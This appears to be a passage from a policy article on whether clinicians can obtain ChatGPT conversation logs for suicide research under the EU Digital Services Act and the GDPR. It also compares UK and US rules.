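Coordinators approve applications, but the Commission is responsible for enforcing a company's duty to comply. It has done so only for public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. According to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, the breaches were a deceptive "blue checkmark", an inadequate advertising archive, and obstacles to research. X's terms of service banned researchers from collecting public posts with their own software, and its official application process made access harder still. X had 90 working days to fix the problems with research access and the advertising archive, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

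The fine shows that the Commission will punish a company for obstructing researchers, but it came two years after the investigation opened, according to PBS's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025). The Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over public data in October 2025, and it accepted binding promises from the online marketplace AliExpress.

A company that withheld chat logs after a reasoned request could face a much larger penalty, up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission opened that case, which concerns scam advertisements, in April 2024 and announced its preliminary findings on 3 December 2026. At that pace, a three-year clinical study could end before the Commission forced a company to supply its data.

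### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Act has no category for large AI services, so the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT has been able to search the web for years. Its search feature has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

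Newly designated companies have four months to comply. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as the end of December 2026, so OpenAI's new duties apply in practice from January 2027. OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks of its service every year, reduce them, pay for an independent audit and give vetted researchers access to data.

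Most people who confide in ChatGPT are not searching the web, and it is unclear whether the designation covers their conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had argued since 2023 for regulating ChatGPT as a search engine, treat the question as open. The designation decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, which supports a broad reading. Article 34 also requires a company to assess risks from its service and "its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think these could include the chat function. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging, and OpenAI could argue that a chat without a search is more like a private message.

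If the Digital Services Act covered only ChatGPT conversations that include a web search, a psychiatrist would receive many requests for facts and few of the long confessional exchanges that worry her most. ChatGPT's software usually determines when to search, and it may do so when a user asks for a crisis line's number but not when a user writes for two hours about feeling worthless. OpenAI could unintentionally change the sample by adjusting when the software searches. Someone would also have to decide whether one search in a 200-message conversation brings the other 199 messages under the law.

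A coordinator will probably have to settle this when the first request for ordinary chats arrives, and OpenAI could challenge the decision in court. Until then, the safest study would be of the search function, because even on the narrow reading Article 34 covers how a search engine selects and ranks what it shows. A psychiatrist could study which sources ChatGPT shows to people who search for methods of suicide, and whether helplines appear among them.

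No other chatbot has its own designation, judging by the October 2026 summary of the Commission's list in *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Claude, the Gemini app and Character.AI are therefore outside Article 40, however many vulnerable users they have. Character.AI matters especially to clinicians because teenagers use it for the kind of emotional role-play that researchers have studied only through a few hundred donated logs. Researchers might still get access to chatbots built into designated services. In its application, AlgorithmWatch treats Google's AI summaries as part of Google Search, and a researcher could make the same argument about Grok, the chatbot built into X. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a paper by the pilot researchers, names large language models as the most urgent gap in the rules, according to its summary.

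### A psychiatrist's application

Suppose a psychiatrist at a Dutch university hospital wants to know how ChatGPT's replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts change over 12 weeks. She asks for the chat histories of some of these users in the EU, with timestamps, model versions and safety flags.

She has to connect the study to a systemic risk. Article 34 lists serious negative consequences for a person's physical and mental well-being, which fits best, though the protection of public health and of minors could also apply. The study must either help identify and explain such a risk or assess what the company does to reduce it. Her question does both, because urging people to seek help is one of ChatGPT's safeguards. A study of which words predict a suicide attempt would use the same logs but would concern illness in general, so a coordinator could reasonably reject it.

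A clinician could use OpenAI's own documents to support her request for data. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Google's 2026 risk assessments added people's use of AI to think about suicide and self-harm, and signs of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. A company's data catalogue is supposed to include data on the risks it has identified. If OpenAI's first assessment lists suicide, she can cite it to show that the risk is real and that OpenAI has relevant data. If the assessment omits suicide, she has a strong argument that outside researchers need to investigate.

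She also has to explain why she cannot get the data elsewhere. The obvious alternative is donated histories, so she would point out that the paid panels contain few suicidal users and that donors behave differently from other users. A request for every flagged user in the EU would be hard to defend as necessary, since reading just 375 histories takes one clinician about a year. She could instead ask to run a labelling program on a large set of histories inside an enclave and read only a sample.

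The published summary of her project creates a small risk. It names the company and describes the data, and an attacker could use that information to plant fake chats before the study begins, as in the Cliopatra attack on Clio. She could avoid this by requesting only conversations from before the summary appeared.

### What the GDPR requires for health data

A conversation about suicidal thoughts is health data under the GDPR. Article 9 prohibits the use of such data unless one of its exceptions applies. The company and the psychiatrist each need an exception under Article 9 and a legal basis under Article 6, which applies to all personal data.

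| | Article 6 | Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, when it provides the logs | A legal obligation, which Article 40 of the DSA creates | Substantial public interest, for which the delegated act supplies the legal basis |
| The psychiatrist, when she analyses them | A task in the public interest, or a legitimate interest | Substantial public interest or scientific research, with a basis in EU or national law |

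OpenAI therefore could not refuse a valid request just by saying that the GDPR forbids it to share health data. The psychiatrist's position depends more on where she works. In its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national data protection authorities, lists German, French, Danish and Finnish laws, among others, that are meant to allow research on health data. It says it has not reviewed those laws. Countries can also set extra conditions for health data, so two members of the same European team may face different rules.

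If no law permits the research, the psychiatrist would need users' explicit consent. OpenAI would then have to contact people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts and ask whether a stranger could read their chats. Only some would agree, so her sample would have the same bias as donated data, which she had applied under Article 40 to avoid.

In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025). The guidelines have chapters on illegal content, advertising, recommendation systems, minors and risk assessment, but none on researchers' access under Article 40. The board urges coordinators and data protection authorities to consult each other, and the delegated act allows coordinators to do so before they set conditions for access. The board's April guidelines give the most detailed advice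 on research, but it published them as a draft for consultation.

Under those guidelines, the psychiatrist would have to formally assess the risks, because large-scale use of health data requires it. She would have to use anonymised data if they could answer her question, and otherwise data with names and other direct identifiers replaced by codes. The board also mentions secure environments and independent ethical oversight as possible safeguards.

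The GDPR normally requires researchers who get personal data from someone else to inform the people it concerns, but it allows exceptions where this would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research. The psychiatrist would not know whom to write to, and telling someone in crisis that a researcher is reading their conversations could frighten them. She would probably publish a general notice instead and ask OpenAI to display it. Users have a right to object, but she could reject an objection if the study were necessary for a task in the public interest under EU or national law.

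This gives users less say than patients have in CRIS, the London archive of psychiatric notes, where patients can opt out and a patient-led committee reviews every project. The delegated act gives users no role in the decision. A coordinator can consult independent experts before it decides, and for a study of suicidal people it should choose at least one who has been suicidal. The act also includes no procedure for a researcher who finds a person in danger, but the coordinator could add one to the request. The act doesn't protect the researcher's copy of the logs from a court order, and the coordinator has no power to do so.

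### Whether OpenAI could send totals instead

OpenAI might answer that it will count the helpline mentions itself and send the psychiatrist a table. Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", which leaves room for this argument. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examines how companies use that gap. It analyses ten company submissions to the Commission on the draft rules, covering 15 of the 25 services designated at the time, and compares them with the data catalogues that companies published from November 2025.

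The companies wanted narrow but differing definitions of "data". Booking.com and Amazon argued that it should mean only raw numerical datasets, X objected to giving access to raw data, and Meta insisted that companies should not have to create new data for researchers. Most catalogues were also mainly numerical. TikTok, Amazon and Temu published tables made up mostly of measurements, while the fashion retailer Zalando offered the widest range, including product tests and documents on content moderation. Annabell argues that such choices favour computational research and push aside qualitative work, such as close reading. Clinicians who want to read transcripts have reason to worry, because that is qualitative work.

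The legal text gives researchers a stronger case for access than the catalogues suggest. The delegated act's examples of data researchers may request include users' comments, individual histories of what people saw and did, and moderation records. Chat transcripts are not on the list, but the Commission presents these as current examples and expects them to change. OpenAI already stores transcripts, so Meta's objection to creating new data would not apply to them. The objection would be stronger if the psychiatrist asked OpenAI to build a new detector for a subtle kind of despair. She could avoid that by requesting the safety flags OpenAI already produces and running her own labelling program in the enclave.

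OpenAI could not insist on giving researchers totals instead of transcripts simply because the transcripts are sensitive. Users' privacy is not one of the two grounds for objecting to a request, although the coordinator must consider it when setting the conditions for access. OpenAI could claim that the design of its safety system is confidential and propose totals as the alternative, but the coordinator would have to find them sufficient for the research.

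The GDPR gives OpenAI a stronger argument, because the psychiatrist is not entitled to personal data if anonymous totals can answer her question. For a study of how often ChatGPT mentions a helpline, a coordinator might well agree with OpenAI. The psychiatrist should therefore explain in her application what totals would not show, such as changes in the chatbot's wording and errors in OpenAI's labels. She could also ask for totals for all flagged users and transcripts for a sample.

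### Britain and the United States

Britain has no working scheme, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. Those regulations would set out who approves researchers, how disputes are resolved and which companies must comply. The public body that the British taskforce has proposed could then run the scheme. The power applies to services under the Online Safety Act, which Parliament wrote mainly for search engines and services where users share content with one another. A private chatbot conversation that involves neither could fall into the same gap as in the EU.

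The United States has no federal equivalent. Congress has not passed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators first proposed in 2021. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would approve research projects and large platforms would have to supply the data. Chris Coons, one of the bill's sponsors, is the senator who asked Mitch Prinstein about a similar law for AI companies.

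California requires companies to file reports instead of giving researchers access to data. Under a 2025 law on companion chatbots, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The reports may not contain personal information, and the office will publish the figures. Clinicians will be able to see whether referrals rise or fall at a given company. The figures will not include people whose suicidal messages the software missed, and a company whose detector improves could report more referrals even if fewer of its users were in crisis.
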